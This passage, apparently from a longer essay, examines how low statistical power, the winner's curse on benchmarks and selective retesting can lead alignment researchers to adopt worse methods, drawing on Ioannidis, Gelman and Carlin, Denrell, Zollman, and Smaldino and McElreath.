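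Low power therefore makes the field miss most of its good ideas, which is at least partly a delay, because someone may test them again. It also means that most of the ideas that pass are useless, so people who build on them waste their effort.

Ioannidis also considers what happens when several teams test the same idea and readers pay attention to whichever team succeeds. With n teams, the share of findings that are true becomes R(1 − βⁿ)/(R + 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ − Rβⁿ). If one idea in ten works and each team has 80% power, this share falls from 64% with one team to 22% with ten, because a useless idea then has a 40% chance of passing at least once. Ioannidis concludes that isolated findings are less trustworthy in fields where many teams compete. He also gives artificial intelligence as an example of a field where methods of analysis are still experimental and researchers report only their best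 results.

The extra teams do harm only if their failures go unpublished. If all ten published, a good idea would typically have eight successes and a useless one would have none or one. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) argue for repeating studies on these grounds in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*. In the example, if two teams with 20% power both get a positive result, the idea is real 64% of the time, the same as after one success at 80% power. But a good idea has only a 4% chance of passing both tests. Moonesinghe and colleagues also cite a survey of links between genes and diseases, in which only 6 of the 166 links studied at least three times had replicated consistently.

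Researchers dispute whether most published findings are false. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed that there are more false claims than many people suspect, but called the proof partly circular, because Ioannidis's model greatly reduces the weight that any study can carry. In his *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, Ioannidis (2007) answered that his examples ranged from 0.1% to 85% of findings being true, depending on the type of research. The formula is uncontroversial, but its result depends heavily on R, which nobody knows for alignment research. If half of the ideas in a field work, 80% of successes are real even at 20% power.

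The formula also divides ideas into true and false, a simplification that *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* (2022) examines. Changing how a model is trained nearly always changes its failure rate a little, so hardly any method has exactly no effect. For a lab choosing between methods, knowing the size and direction of the difference is more useful than knowing whether there is one.

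### Errors of size and sign

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) defines two errors that can affect a statistically significant estimate. In a Type S (sign) error, the estimate points in the wrong direction. In a Type M (magnitude) error, it is too large or too small. The exaggeration ratio measures Type M error as the average size of the significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect.

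At 80% power, significant estimates are 12% too large on average and almost never have the wrong sign, so neither error is a serious problem. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below about 50%, and wrong signs become a problem when it is below about 10%.

Their main example is a study of 2,972 people which reported that the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time, compared with 48% for everyone else. This 8-point difference was statistically significant, but its standard error was 3.3 points, and known influences mostly change the sex ratio by about 1 percentage point or less. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant result would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would be about 8 times too large on average. If the true difference were 0.3 points, a significant result would have the wrong sign about 40% of the time and would be about 25 times too large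 on average.

The same calculation applies to methods with failure rates of 45% and 50%. With 150 prompts each, the standard error of the difference is 5.8 points, so a measured gap is significant only if it is at least 11.3 points. The true gap is 5 points, so every significant gap is more than twice the true size. The average one is about 2.8 times the true size, so a reader of published results would see gaps of around 14 points. Fewer than 2% of the significant results would favour the wrong method.

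A lab that picks the better score in this comparison chooses the worse method 19% of the time. Requiring a statistically significant difference reduces that to under 2%, but the lab then gets an answer only 14% of the time. The rest of the time, it has to test more prompts or leave the question open. The significance threshold therefore reduces misdirection but causes delay, and the few results that pass it greatly exaggerate how much the better method helps.

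This protection weakens when the gap is smaller. If the true gap were 1 point, about 31% of significant results would favour the wrong method. If the lab only adopted that method, it would lose just 1 point. But the lab would have measured a gap of at least 11 points, and might reorganise its research around an advantage that doesn't exist.

Some researchers doubt that these two errors are worth calculating. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, argues that the error of sign duplicates quantities that statisticians already use, such as the false positive rate of a one-sided test. To explain exaggeration, he prefers to teach people about the smallest effect that could be significant, which is 11.3 points in this example. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, the article behind his post, recommends testing whether an effect exceeds some minimum that matters. Gelman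 replied that he still thinks researchers should do this kind of calculation before nearly every study. Both sides accept that selecting significant results from small studies exaggerates effects. A lab that knew its test could not show a gap under 11.3 points to be significant would have the most important part of the warning.

In the same reply, Gelman says he seldom needs corrections for multiple comparisons because he uses multilevel models, which estimate many effects together and shrink them towards one another. This seems the better approach for a lab choosing among 16 methods, because even when no method would pass a threshold, shrinkage still gives the lab a best guess and a realistic idea of how good that guess is.

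### How much luck is in a leaderboard

Xu and colleagues estimated the winner's curse on real leaderboards. They repeatedly drew a random selection of tasks from the benchmark, ranked the models on it, and measured how much better the winner did there than on the whole benchmark. The average difference, scaled to the full number of tasks, estimates how much luck contributed to the top score. Because they kept each model's own results on each task, the estimate accounts for models' tendency to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

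On SWE-bench Verified, which scored 173 models on 500 tasks, two models tied for first at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that luck added 0.9 points to that score. During 2025, the top score rose 13 times, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

An inflation of 0.9 points is surprisingly small. With 500 tasks, a single score near 79% has a chance error of about 1.8 points, and the luckiest of 173 equally good models with independent errors would score nearly 5 points too high. But most of the 173 models are too weak to reach the top by luck, and the strong ones solve many of the same tasks, so they share much of their chance error. Estimating the winner's curse from the number of leaderboard entries therefore greatly overstates it. The number of close contenders matters more, and in this case they are roughly the 13 top models that Xu and colleagues could not separate.

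The winner's curse was larger on smaller benchmarks. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the two largest figures came from tests with only 50 tasks. When Xu and colleagues checked their correction against scores on held-out tasks, it reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. The correction can also be too large. In a simulation where one model was really 10 points better than its only rival, luck inflated the top score by almost nothing, but the method still subtracted about 0.2 points.

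If the scores are equally noisy, a new leader is more likely than not to be the better model, even when it beats the previous record by less than 0.9 points. Another of their simulations shows how little a wrong choice may lose. Two models with true scores of 50% and 50.5% each attempted 500 tasks, and the worse one won 43% of the time. Choosing it meant losing half a point of true score, or about 0.2 points averaged over all runs. The winning score was too high by about 1.2 points on average, so believing it led to a much larger error than using it only to choose a model.

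Enlarging a benchmark reduces the inflation slowly. Xu and colleagues give the rule N ≳ (δ/ε)², where N is the number of tasks, ε is the acceptable inflation, and δ depends on how many models are in close contention and how much their results vary. Halving the inflation therefore takes about four times as many tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, they calculate that keeping the inflation to 1 point takes about 630 tasks, half a point about 2,500, and a tenth of a point about 63,000. These figures start from a slightly higher estimate of the current inflation, 1.12 points. By the same rule, the winning score on a test with 150 prompts and equally close contenders would be about 2 points too high. Subtracting the estimated luck from the score needs no new tasks, but it cannot show which of the 13 leading models is best.

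## When does noise systematically favour worse methods?

When every method's score is equally noisy, the top scorer is still the best choice. It may not be if some scores are noisier than others, if a method keeps the same extreme luck through every round of selection, or if researchers retest only the methods that did well. Selective retesting is probably the most common of these in research, and it does harm mainly because good methods that score badly at first never get a second test.

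### Some scores are noisier than others

Suppose a lab is choosing between two new methods for training a model to refuse harmful requests. One team tested the first method on 600 prompts, and the model answered 234 (39%). Another team tested the second method on only 40 prompts, and the model answered 12 (30%). As in the earlier example, methods of this kind fail on 45% of requests on average, and their true failure rates have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The first method is the better choice, even though the second scored much better.

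If we measure both scores and quality as distances from the average, in units where the variance of true quality is 1, a method's expected quality is its score divided by 1 + v, where v is the variance of the noise. If v is 0.25, a score of 1.5 implies an expected quality of 1.5/1.25, or 1.2. If v is 4, a score of 4 implies an expected quality of 4/5, or 0.8. Tests with 600 and 40 prompts have roughly these two noise levels, so the lab should expect true failure rates of about 40% for the first method and 42% for the second. Shrinkage reverses the order because it divides the first method's lead by 1.25 and the second's by 5. The second method would have the higher expected quality only if it failed on 8 or fewer of its 40 prompts.

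The error becomes systematic when a lab ranks many methods. Suppose it scores eight methods on about 600 prompts each and eight on about 40, and the two groups are equally good on average. The top raw score will come from the 40-prompt group about 86% of the time, and the winner will on average be 3.4 points better than the average method. If the lab considered only the 600-prompt group, its winner would be 5.1 points better on average. If it instead shrank all 16 scores towards the average, each by the right amount for its noise, and then chose the highest, the winner would be 5.3 points better. The noisier scores therefore help only if the lab corrects for their noise.

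The blogger titotal simulated the same noise levels in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), which is about choosing between charitable projects. The true number of lives saved per project had a standard deviation of 100, and the errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 for well-grounded projects and 200 for speculative ones. A speculative project had the highest estimate 93% of the time and was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the speculative projects nearly doubled the average number of lives saved. That is close to the largest loss these noise levels can cause, because the true value of the speculative project with the highest estimate is on average half as far above the mean as that of the top pick from an equal number of well-grounded projects.

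Unequal noise favours badly measured methods, which aren't necessarily bad methods, and only when the bar is high. Noise spreads scores in both directions, so if the lab with 16 methods discarded only the lowest-scoring quarter, nearly two-thirds of the discarded methods would come from the badly measured half.

In alignment research, the newest methods probably have the noisiest measurements. Several groups may have rerun an established method as a baseline, while a new one has only its inventors' results. Expensive methods also tend to get fewer training runs. If these patterns hold, new and expensive methods are more likely to come first in a table of raw scores than they should be.

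### When nobody knows how noisy a score is

In a 2012 paper, *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu present a model in which the best performers can be less skilled than people who did merely well. *A normative theory of luck* explains that exceptional success tends to occur in exceptional circumstances, where early success strongly reinforces itself and early luck can therefore overwhelm merit.

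For example, suppose good methods pass any one test 60% of the time, bad methods pass 40% of the time, and the two kinds are equally common. Ten groups test each method. For half of the methods, each group trains its own model, so the ten results are independent. For the other half, all ten groups download the same trained model and get the same result.

A method that passes eight of its ten tests must have had independent results, and it has a 92% chance of being good. A method that passes all ten almost certainly had one result repeated ten times, since even a good method would pass ten independent tests only 0.6% of the time. It has in effect passed only one test, so its chance of being good is 60%. If the groups had recorded which models they tested, readers could avoid being misled, because they would know whether ten passes came from independent results, which would mean a 98% chance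 of being good, or from one repeated result, which would mean 60%.

In 2019, readers of the Effective Altruism Forum discussed whether Denrell and Liu's result applies to choosing which causes to support. One worried that it might, because the value of AI safety research is much more uncertain than the short-term benefits of giving people cash. Another found it odd to assume that luck matters more for some options than for others, and said that anyone who can estimate how reliable the evaluations are can correct for this. The first reader replied that evidence often does vary in this way. For example, one job applicant may have a long track record while another has only done a brief work test. But the first reader also wondered whether the effect would disappear if people knew how reliable each estimate was.

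The effect does disappear when the noise levels are known. Shrinkage then puts the options back in the right order, using each score's noise variance as the only extra information. The table below compares this with a case where the noise variance is unknown and equally likely to be 0.25 or 4. It gives the expected quality behind each score, in the same units as before.

| Score | Noise variance known to be 0.25 | Noise variance known to be 4 | Noise variance unknown |
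|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 1.5 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 2.25 | 1.80 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| 3.5 | 2.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 3.20 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

In the last column, all scores between about 2 and 4 imply nearly the same quality, because a higher score is also more likely to come from a noisy measurement. A score of 3.5 implies slightly lower quality than a score of 2.25. The reversal is small here, and the main loss is that the lab can no longer tell its best methods apart.

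A lab that corrects for noise can still choose the worse method if its noise estimate is wrong, and a lab is more likely to have a wrong estimate than no estimate. Suppose one method scores 10 points above average after a single training run and 1,560 test prompts, and another scores 8 points above average over five training runs with 150 prompts each. Training runs of the same method vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, but the lab's error bars include only the variation from prompts. When the lab uses those error bars to shrink the two leads, it gets 9.1 and 6.6 points, so it picks the first method. With the correct noise levels, it would have got 4.8 and 5.7 points and picked the second.

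titotal considers such corrections hard to make in practice, because they depend on the true spread of the options, the size of the errors and how far the errors are correlated. GiveWell, which recommends charities, makes no explicit correction for the winner's curse, but it does use rougher ones. It multiplies its estimate of the benefits of deworming by 0.13, for instance, to allow for doubts about whether the evidence would replicate. Commenting on *The best cause will disappoint you*, Alex Berger of Coefficient Giving, which funded Resolution, wrote that the issue affects Coefficient Giving too. He gave it as one reason among many to like "worldview diversification", which means dividing money between different views of what does the most good.

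A noisy high score can still be a good reason to run another test. In the example of the two methods tested on 600 and 40 prompts, the second method has about a one in three chance of being better. Thoroughly retesting it would improve the lab's final choice by about 0.7 points on average, compared with 0.2 points for retesting the first as thoroughly. An answer in *Given the optimizer's cause, how do I optimally pick a cause area?* makes this argument about careers. If a very uncertain option looks exceptionally promising, good research on it is valuable because many people will then decide whether to pursue it.

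This justifies testing the option but not building on it. A lab that responds to the 40-prompt result by writing 600 new prompts to retest the method is handling the noise sensibly. If it starts a large training run instead, it is probably choosing the wrong method.

### Luck that stays with a method

Repeated selection works differently when a method's luck carries over from one round to the next. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) simulates this with 50 firms. Each firm is skilled or unskilled with equal probability, and its performance is its skill (1 or 0) plus luck. In every period, the worst-performing tenth close, and new firms with the same chance of being skilled replace them.

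The share of skilled firms kept rising when firms drew new luck each period. It also rose when each firm kept the luck it started with, if that luck followed a bell curve. If the fixed luck was heavy-tailed (a t-distribution with one degree of freedom), the share rose at first and then fell back towards one half, where it had started. In that case, firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20.

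A firm with fixed luck survives as long as its performance is above a bar, and the bar rises as weaker firms close. The share of skilled firms among those above the bar depends only on the distribution of luck:

| Height of the bar | Skilled share, bell-curve luck | Skilled share, heavy-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 60% |
| 1 | 76% | 67% |
| 2 | 87% | 63% |
| 5 | 99% | 55% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 53% |

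To clear a bar of 10, an unskilled firm needs luck of at least 10 and a skilled firm needs luck of at least 9. On a bell curve, luck of at least 9 is more than ten thousand times as common as luck of at least 10, so nearly every firm above the bar is skilled. Under the heavy-tailed distribution, luck of at least 9 is only 11% more common, so skill makes little difference to which firms clear the bar.

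Denrell and colleagues prove that the share of skilled firms returns to one half exactly when luck has a "long tail", meaning that for any fixed y, the ratio P(luck > c + y)/P(luck > c) approaches 1 as c grows. Having more extreme values than a bell curve isn't enough. The Laplace distribution has more, but under it the share levels off and doesn't fall.

With this kind of heavy-tailed luck, passing several fresh tests at a moderate standard is much stronger evidence of skill than an extremely high score on one test. A firm that clears a bar of 1 once has a 67% chance of being skilled. If it clears the same bar three times, with new luck each time, the chance rises to 89%. If it instead clears a bar of 10 on a single test, the chance falls from 67% to 53%.

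A reused test set is like fixed luck. If researchers keep comparing the same trained models on the same prompts, the same luck affects every round, and repeatedly dropping the worst tenth amounts to picking the top score once. Writing new prompts and training new models redraws the luck. The problem is worse for research than for firms. A firm with lasting luck does make more money, and average performance in the simulation kept rising while skill declined, but a lucky benchmark score doesn't make a method any safer for the people who use it.

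Ordinary sampling error probably can't cause this reversal in alignment research. With 150 prompts, the error roughly follows a bell curve, so reusing the prompts loses information but doesn't make the top scorer a poor choice. Rare but large measurement errors are more dangerous. Suppose one method in 100 has a bug that makes the model return blank answers, which the grader counts as refusals. The measured failure rate is then close to zero. Among 200 methods, there is an 87% chance that at least one has the bug. A method with the bug would then rank first, though its true failure rate would be about 45%, the average for all methods. Without the bug, the top method would have a measured failure rate of about 30% and a true rate of probably about 37%.

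Reading a few of the answers would reveal this bug, but testing on more prompts would not. A perfect score usually makes people suspicious enough to read the answers, so a bug that raises a score by ten points may do more damage than one that raises it by forty.

Luck can also build up. In another simulation by Denrell and colleagues, each firm's performance was its performance in the previous period plus a new draw of heavy-tailed luck. The share of skilled firms still eventually fell if enough firms closed in each period.

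Heavy tails in the quality of the methods have the opposite effect. If a few methods are far better than the others and the noise follows a bell curve, most extreme scores reflect real quality. A reader of *The best cause will disappoint you* similarly objected that causes differ so much in expected impact that the winner's curse is a fairly minor problem. The objection would apply to alignment if the best methods turned out to be many times better than the rest, but it is much weaker for methods that differ by a few percentage points.

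### Only the winners get a second test

A method that does well by luck attracts follow-up work, which tends to expose the luck, but one that does badly by luck gets no follow-up. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. They argue that people and organisations that repeat whatever has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and novel ones.

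Suppose a lab compares each new method with its current one, using 150 prompts for both. It keeps testing a new method on fresh prompts while the method is ahead on average, and permanently drops it once it falls behind. If the new method is 5 points better, it has a 19% chance of being dropped after the first test and about a 25% chance of being dropped at some point. A method that is 5 points worse also has a 19% chance of surviving the first test, but the lab will always drop it eventually, after fewer than two further tests on average.

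In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell proves that the bias remains even if people use the worse-looking option less often without abandoning it. Most learners who update by Bayes' rule also underestimate options in this way. If people stop testing a method they wrongly rejected, the mistake is permanent. But if they still give it one test in ten, the evidence will eventually favour it again, and noise will only have caused a delay.

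Even without noise, researchers might drop a good method too early because it starts out weak and improves with practice. Denrell and colleagues describe another simulation by Denrell and March, in which one technology gave a fixed payoff and the other gave a low payoff that grew with practice. Firms with the second technology were likely to fail before its advantage appeared, even when it was better in the long run. A first test of an immature alignment method might mislead researchers in the same way, and a more precise test would not help.

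Even researchers who test carefully may settle on a worse method. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a seller who doesn't know how many customers will buy at each of several prices and learns only by trying them. The seller wants to maximise total profit, counting later profits for less than earlier ones. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, summarise the result: even a seller who follows the best possible policy can't be certain of ever learning the true demand. The seller may settle on a worse price forever without having made any error of reasoning.

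The same thing can happen to a lab. Suppose a new method scores 4 points worse than the established one on a test that is half noise. The best guess is that the new method is really 2 points worse, but there is a 24% chance that it is better. A decisive retest would let the lab choose the better method, which would add an average of 0.4 points to every later project. If doing the retest sets the lab back by the equivalent of 10 points on one project, the lab needs 25 later projects to make up the loss. A lab with only five projects left should drop the new method without retesting, even though there is a 24% chance that this will be a lasting mistake.

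A lab that expects only a few more years of useful research is therefore right to retest less, though this means it will make more permanent mistakes. A retest might easily be worthwhile for the whole field, which has many more projects ahead than any one lab. But groups that share results may each leave the retest to someone else.

The danger is greater for people who always do what looks best at the moment. Harrison and colleagues analyse a seller who knows that one of two demand curves is correct, but not which. In one of their examples, both curves give a customer a 50% chance of buying at a price of 1, so sales at that price don't show which curve is correct. A seller who always charges the price that currently looks most profitable can drift towards such a price and stop learning. Policies modified to avoid uninformative prices prevent this. Their expected loss, compared with a seller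 who knew the true curve, stays below a fixed limit however many customers arrive.

A safety test can be uninformative in the same way. If two methods both refuse nearly every prompt in it, rerunning the test will not lead researchers to reconsider the one they rejected, even if that method is better on harder requests.

### Lost good ideas against promoted bad ones

In the earlier example of a field with 1,000 ideas, of which 100 work, 45 useless ideas and 14 good ones pass the first test at 14% power. If researchers then retest only the ideas that passed, this time with 80% power, about 2 useless ideas and 11 good ones remain. Retesting removes nearly all the useless ideas that passed by chance, but it doesn't recover the 86 good ideas that failed the first test.

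Lost good ideas therefore greatly outnumber promoted bad ones, but which is worse also depends on how much the good ideas vary in quality. If the 100 good ideas are interchangeable, losing 86 of them hardly matters. If they vary and a random 14 survive, the best survivor will on average be about 0.8 standard deviations worse than the best of all 100, or about 3 points worse if the standard deviation is 4 points. The real loss would be smaller, because the best ideas have the largest effects and so are the most likely to pass. It would be much larger if only one or two of the ideas could have solved the problem.

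When a bad idea passes, the work people do on it before a retest exposes it is wasted. If each of the 59 ideas that passed gets a year of work before its retest, the field puts 45 years of work into useless ideas and 14 into good ones. That is a terrible use of a small field's time, but it counts as delay because it ends when the retests come in. The loss of good ideas counts as misdirection because no later test is coming for them. If researchers also fail to retest the ideas that passed, the bad ones stay and become misdirection too.

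Retesting the ideas that failed would recover some of the good ones, but only 86 of the 941 failures were good, so researchers would have to retest about 11 failures for each good idea they had a chance of recovering. Denrell and March point out that being slower to give up on ideas also makes people more likely to persist with options that are poor in both the short and the long run.

In a field with many similar ideas, this drawback may outweigh the benefit. Where there are only a few distinct approaches and researchers do retest the winners, losing good ideas is probably the greater harm. These losses are also much harder to notice. People can read about failed replications of a promoted idea, but a good idea that failed one unlucky test looks exactly like the 855 useless ones that failed with it.

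## Can a research community settle on a worse approach because its evidence is weak?

It can, but weak evidence is rarely enough by itself. In most models of scientific communities, weak evidence only slows researchers down unless they also favour their own camp or stop testing whatever looks worse. Rewards for positive results also increase the risk, because they can lower a field's standards of evidence. These models describe science in general, so applying them to alignment research is an inference.

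### Favouring one's own camp

To test Friedman's view that weak evidence only slows research, Akerlof and Michaillat modelled how scientists get permanent jobs. In their model, each scientist follows one of two paradigms, or broad approaches to a subject. One describes the world better, but nobody knows which. Established scientists train students, who keep their teacher's paradigm for life. Each student then applies for a permanent post, and a randomly chosen established scientist decides whether they get it.

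Candidates from the better camp do better work on average, but the quality of anyone's work depends partly on luck. An impartial evaluator would reject a candidate from the better camp with probability α and one from the worse camp with a higher probability, 1 − β, which Akerlof and Michaillat call the power. Real evaluators also favor their own camp, by an amount ε. An evaluator from the worse camp rejects a candidate from the better camp with probability (1 + ε)α and accepts one from the worse camp with probability (1 + ε)β. For an evaluator from the better camp, these probabilities are (1 − ε)α and (1 − ε)β.

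If σ is the better camp's share of the permanent posts and λ is the rate at which each established scientist trains students, the share changes at the rate

dσ/dt = λσ(1 − σ)J(σ), where J(σ) = 1 − (1 + ε)(α + β) + 2ε(α + β)σ.

J is the better camp's acceptance rate minus the other camp's, so the better camp grows when J is positive and shrinks when it is negative.

Suppose impartial evaluators would reject 30% of better candidates and 40% of worse ones. If evaluators have no preference between the camps, J is always 0.1 and the better camp always wins. If each established scientist trains one student a year, the better camp's share takes about 44 years to grow from 10% to 90%. It would take 9 years if evaluators could reject 80% of worse candidates instead of 40%. Friedman's claim holds in this case, and low power causes only delay.

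Now suppose that ε is 0.2. If the better camp has 10% of the posts, nine out of ten candidates face an evaluator from the worse camp. About 65% of better candidates get a post, compared with 70% of worse ones, and the better camp shrinks. The two camps do equally well when the better camp's share is

σ* = ½[1 − (1 − α − β)/(ε(α + β))],

which is 22% here. Below that share the worse paradigm takes over completely, and above it the better one does. If impartial evaluators would reject 50% of worse candidates instead of 40%, J is positive at every share and the trap disappears.

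The trap exists only if the gap between the two rejection rates is smaller than ε/(1 + ε), which is about 17 percentage points in this example. With the original gap of 10 points, evaluators would need a preference of more than 11% to create a trap. As the gap approaches zero, the threshold σ* rises towards one half, no matter how slight the preference is. A new approach nearly always starts with few followers, so even a threshold of 22% is hard to reach.

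Noise and favouritism are therefore harmful in combination. More research of the same standard doesn't help a camp that has fallen below the threshold, because its opponents judge most of the results. Better tests do help, and a small improvement may be enough. A camp with the better approach and 10% of the posts starts growing again once the power of the tests rises from 40% to about 44%.

Akerlof and Michaillat illustrate this with the history of astronomy. Copernicus published his Sun-centred model in 1543, but few astronomers accepted it for most of a century, until Galileo's telescopes made the older model hard to defend. Their medical examples have less to do with noise, because doctors had strong evidence but didn't use it to choose their colleagues. In the nineteenth century, the physician John Hughes Bennett treated 105 pneumonia patients without bloodletting and none died, whereas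 more than a third had died when bloodletting was standard. A leading textbook still recommended local bloodletting in 1909. These cases show that good ideas can go unaccepted for a long time, but not how often this happens, since Akerlof and Michaillat picked them to fit their model.

Alignment research probably meets the model's condition of low statistical power. If reviewers backed only ideas that showed a significant improvement on a test with 150 prompts, they would back 14% of the ideas that cut a failure rate from 50% to 45% and 5% of the useless ones. With a gap of only 9 percentage points, a preference of about 10% among reviewers for their own approach would create a trap. Such a preference is plausible in a small field, where the people qualified to judge a grant or a paper often work on one of the competing approaches. The model doesn't depend on tenure, and Akerlof and Michaillat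 suggest it could also describe grants, hiring and publication.

The assumption that nobody switches approaches fits alignment research less well, since the Google DeepMind group gave up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. Researchers who switch when the evidence changes can keep a better approach with few followers from being abandoned. The trap is also more plausible for broad research programmes, which people build careers around, than for two ways of training a model to refuse harmful requests, since few people feel loyal to a training method.

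### Sharing bad luck

A community can also abandon a better approach without any favouritism. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) gives the example of four medical researchers choosing between a well-understood treatment and a new one that is in fact better. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment that looks better to them, so only two test the new one.

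Suppose a new treatment is better than the old one, but each of two experiments on it has a 40% chance of pointing the wrong way. There is a 16% chance (0.4²) that both do. If everyone sees both results, even the most optimistic researcher's estimate of the chance that the new treatment is better falls from 66% to 46%, and everyone stops working on it. Further work on the old treatment provides no evidence about the new one, so the mistake is permanent. If the optimist had seen only her own bad result, she would still have put the chance at 56% and run another experiment.

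The 16% covers only the first round. If later experiments are equally unreliable, the group gives up on the new treatment as soon as misleading results outnumber correct ones by two. The probability that this eventually happens is (0.4/0.6)², or 44%. If the two researchers testing the new treatment saw only their own results, the chance that both would eventually give up would be 30%.

More reliable experiments change this result. In the table below, the four researchers start with the same beliefs as before, but their experiments now compare two alignment methods on 150 prompts each. The table counts only which method scored better.

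| Experiment | Chance that one result misleads | Better option abandoned if all share results | Better option abandoned if results stay private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zollman's example | 40% | 44% | 30% |
| True gap of 1 point | 43% | 43% | 32% |
| True gap of 5 points, with variation between training runs | 27% | 14% | 14% |
| True gap of 5 points | 19% | 6% | 6% |

The group seldom abandons the better method when the gap is 5 points, and keeping results private makes no difference. It often does so when the gap is only 1 point, but the mistake does little harm unless the method would have improved much more with further work.

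Zollman simulated larger communities, with 10,000 runs for each pattern of communication. Groups in which researchers saw only their neighbours' results were more likely to find the better option than groups in which everyone saw all the results, but they took much longer. In six-person groups, about four times as many researchers switched options after a disappointing round when everyone saw all the results.

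Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that this advantage of poor communication appears only on hard problems. In Zollman's simulations, one option succeeded 50% of the time and the other 50.1%, and researchers tried their chosen option 1,000 times per round. With a difference that small, the results of 1,000 trials favour the worse option nearly half the time. When Rosenstock and colleagues raised the better option's success rate to 51%, six researchers who saw only their neighbours' results were right only about 2 percentage points more often than six who shared everything. At 53% there was effectively no difference.

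Larger groups also benefit less from isolation. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group found the better option 99.1% of the time, and the group arranged in a ring found it every time. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group. Avoiding a 1% chance of error would usually not justify such a long delay in a research field.

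Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that cutting communication is poor advice, because collecting more data or having researchers test options they don't currently favour works better. They agree with Zollman that a community needs some disagreement for a while, so that somebody keeps testing a good option after its first bad results. That disagreement can come from stubborn researchers just as well as from isolated ones.

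Real examples of a community misled by sharing too much are hard to find. Philosophers have often cited the history of stomach ulcers, which bacteria usually cause. According to the standard account, the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined 1,180 people in 1954, found no bacteria in their stomachs, and persuaded other researchers to drop the right explanation for about thirty years. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) analysed the medical literature from the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial explanation. Earlier teams had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others couldn't reproduce their results. Surgery and drugs that reduced stomach acid also seemed to help patients.

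Palmer's error was in any case bias and not noise, because he used a stain that is unsuitable for detecting these bacteria.

In Zollman's model, a community can settle on a worse approach if everyone works on whichever approach currently looks best and an approach produces evidence only when someone works on it. The community then makes the same mistake as a single experimenter who stops testing an option too early. Alignment research probably meets the second condition for new methods, because a method that nobody runs produces no results. Established methods are less at risk of being wrongly abandoned, since researchers tend to keep running them as baselines.

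The first condition seems less likely to hold. Alignment researchers disagree about what looks promising, and some, like the theorists at Resolution, don't choose their work by test scores. The danger is probably greatest for methods that need a very large training run. Perhaps only a handful of companies can test these, and two or three discouraging results might end the work.

### Rewards for positive results

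These models keep the quality of experiments fixed, but researchers choose how carefully to work, and careers may reward less careful work. In *Current Incentives for Scientists Lead to Underpowered Studies with Erroneous Conclusions*, Higginson and Munafò (2016) calculated the best strategy for advancing a scientist's career. The scientist divides a fixed budget between looking for new effects and checking known ones, and can publish a new effect only if it is statistically significant. With realistic values for the model's other parameters, the scientist should spend most of the budget on small studies of new effects, with a power of 10% to 40%. About half of the published conclusions would then be wrong.

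The same arithmetic applies to safety tests. Suppose one idea in ten cuts a model's failure rate from 50% to 45%, the others do nothing, and a researcher has a total of 15,600 prompts per method to divide among tests. Ten tests with 1,560 prompts each would give about 1.3 publishable successes, of which 0.8 would be real. Running 104 tests with 150 prompts each would instead give about 6, of which 1.5 would be real.

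Small studies therefore yield nearly five times as many publications. They also find more of the good ideas, but these are mixed with more than four false successes. Starting with small studies is reasonable if somebody then checks the results. In Higginson and Munafò's model, the same rewards discourage this checking, because testing a known effect again earns less credit than finding a new one.

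Alignment researchers may economise on repeat training runs rather than on prompts. In Higginson and Munafò's model, a high fixed cost for starting a study makes very small studies less attractive. The main fixed cost in alignment research is often training, and a second training run with a new seed costs about as much as trying a new idea. If careers depend on new ideas, researchers will probably skip the second run.

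Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, show that weak methods can spread even if nobody chooses them to advance their career. In their simulation, 100 labs test hypotheses, one in ten of which is true. Labs publish replications whatever the result, but publish other studies only when the result is positive. Each lab has a level of effort, and more effort reduces false positives but slows the lab down. From time to time a lab closes, and a new one opens that copies one of the most successful existing labs, with small random changes.

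Smaldino and McElreath compare a careful lab with a careless one, both with 80% power. The careful lab starts a study in 62.5% of periods and has a false positive rate of 5%. The careless lab starts a study in 76.5% of periods and has a false positive rate of 20%. Over 100 periods, the careful lab would publish about 8 positive results, 5 of them true, and the careless lab would publish about 20, 6 of them true. New labs therefore tend to copy the careless lab, even though everyone is honest.

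Retesting slowed this decline but didn't stop it. In one version, labs whose results failed to replicate lost 100 times what they had gained by publishing them. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort eventually fell to the minimum. Some careless labs escaped detection by luck, and other labs imitated them most because they had the highest scores.

Real research provides some evidence of the same stagnation. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences between 1960 and 2011. The average power to detect a small effect was 24%, and it didn't improve over the five decades, although statisticians complained about it throughout. This fits the model, but a simpler explanation, such as the high cost of large studies, would fit too. Smaldino and McElreath also acknowledge that they didn't test how their results depend on all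 of the model's assumptions, and that the number of publications is rarely the only thing that decides a career.

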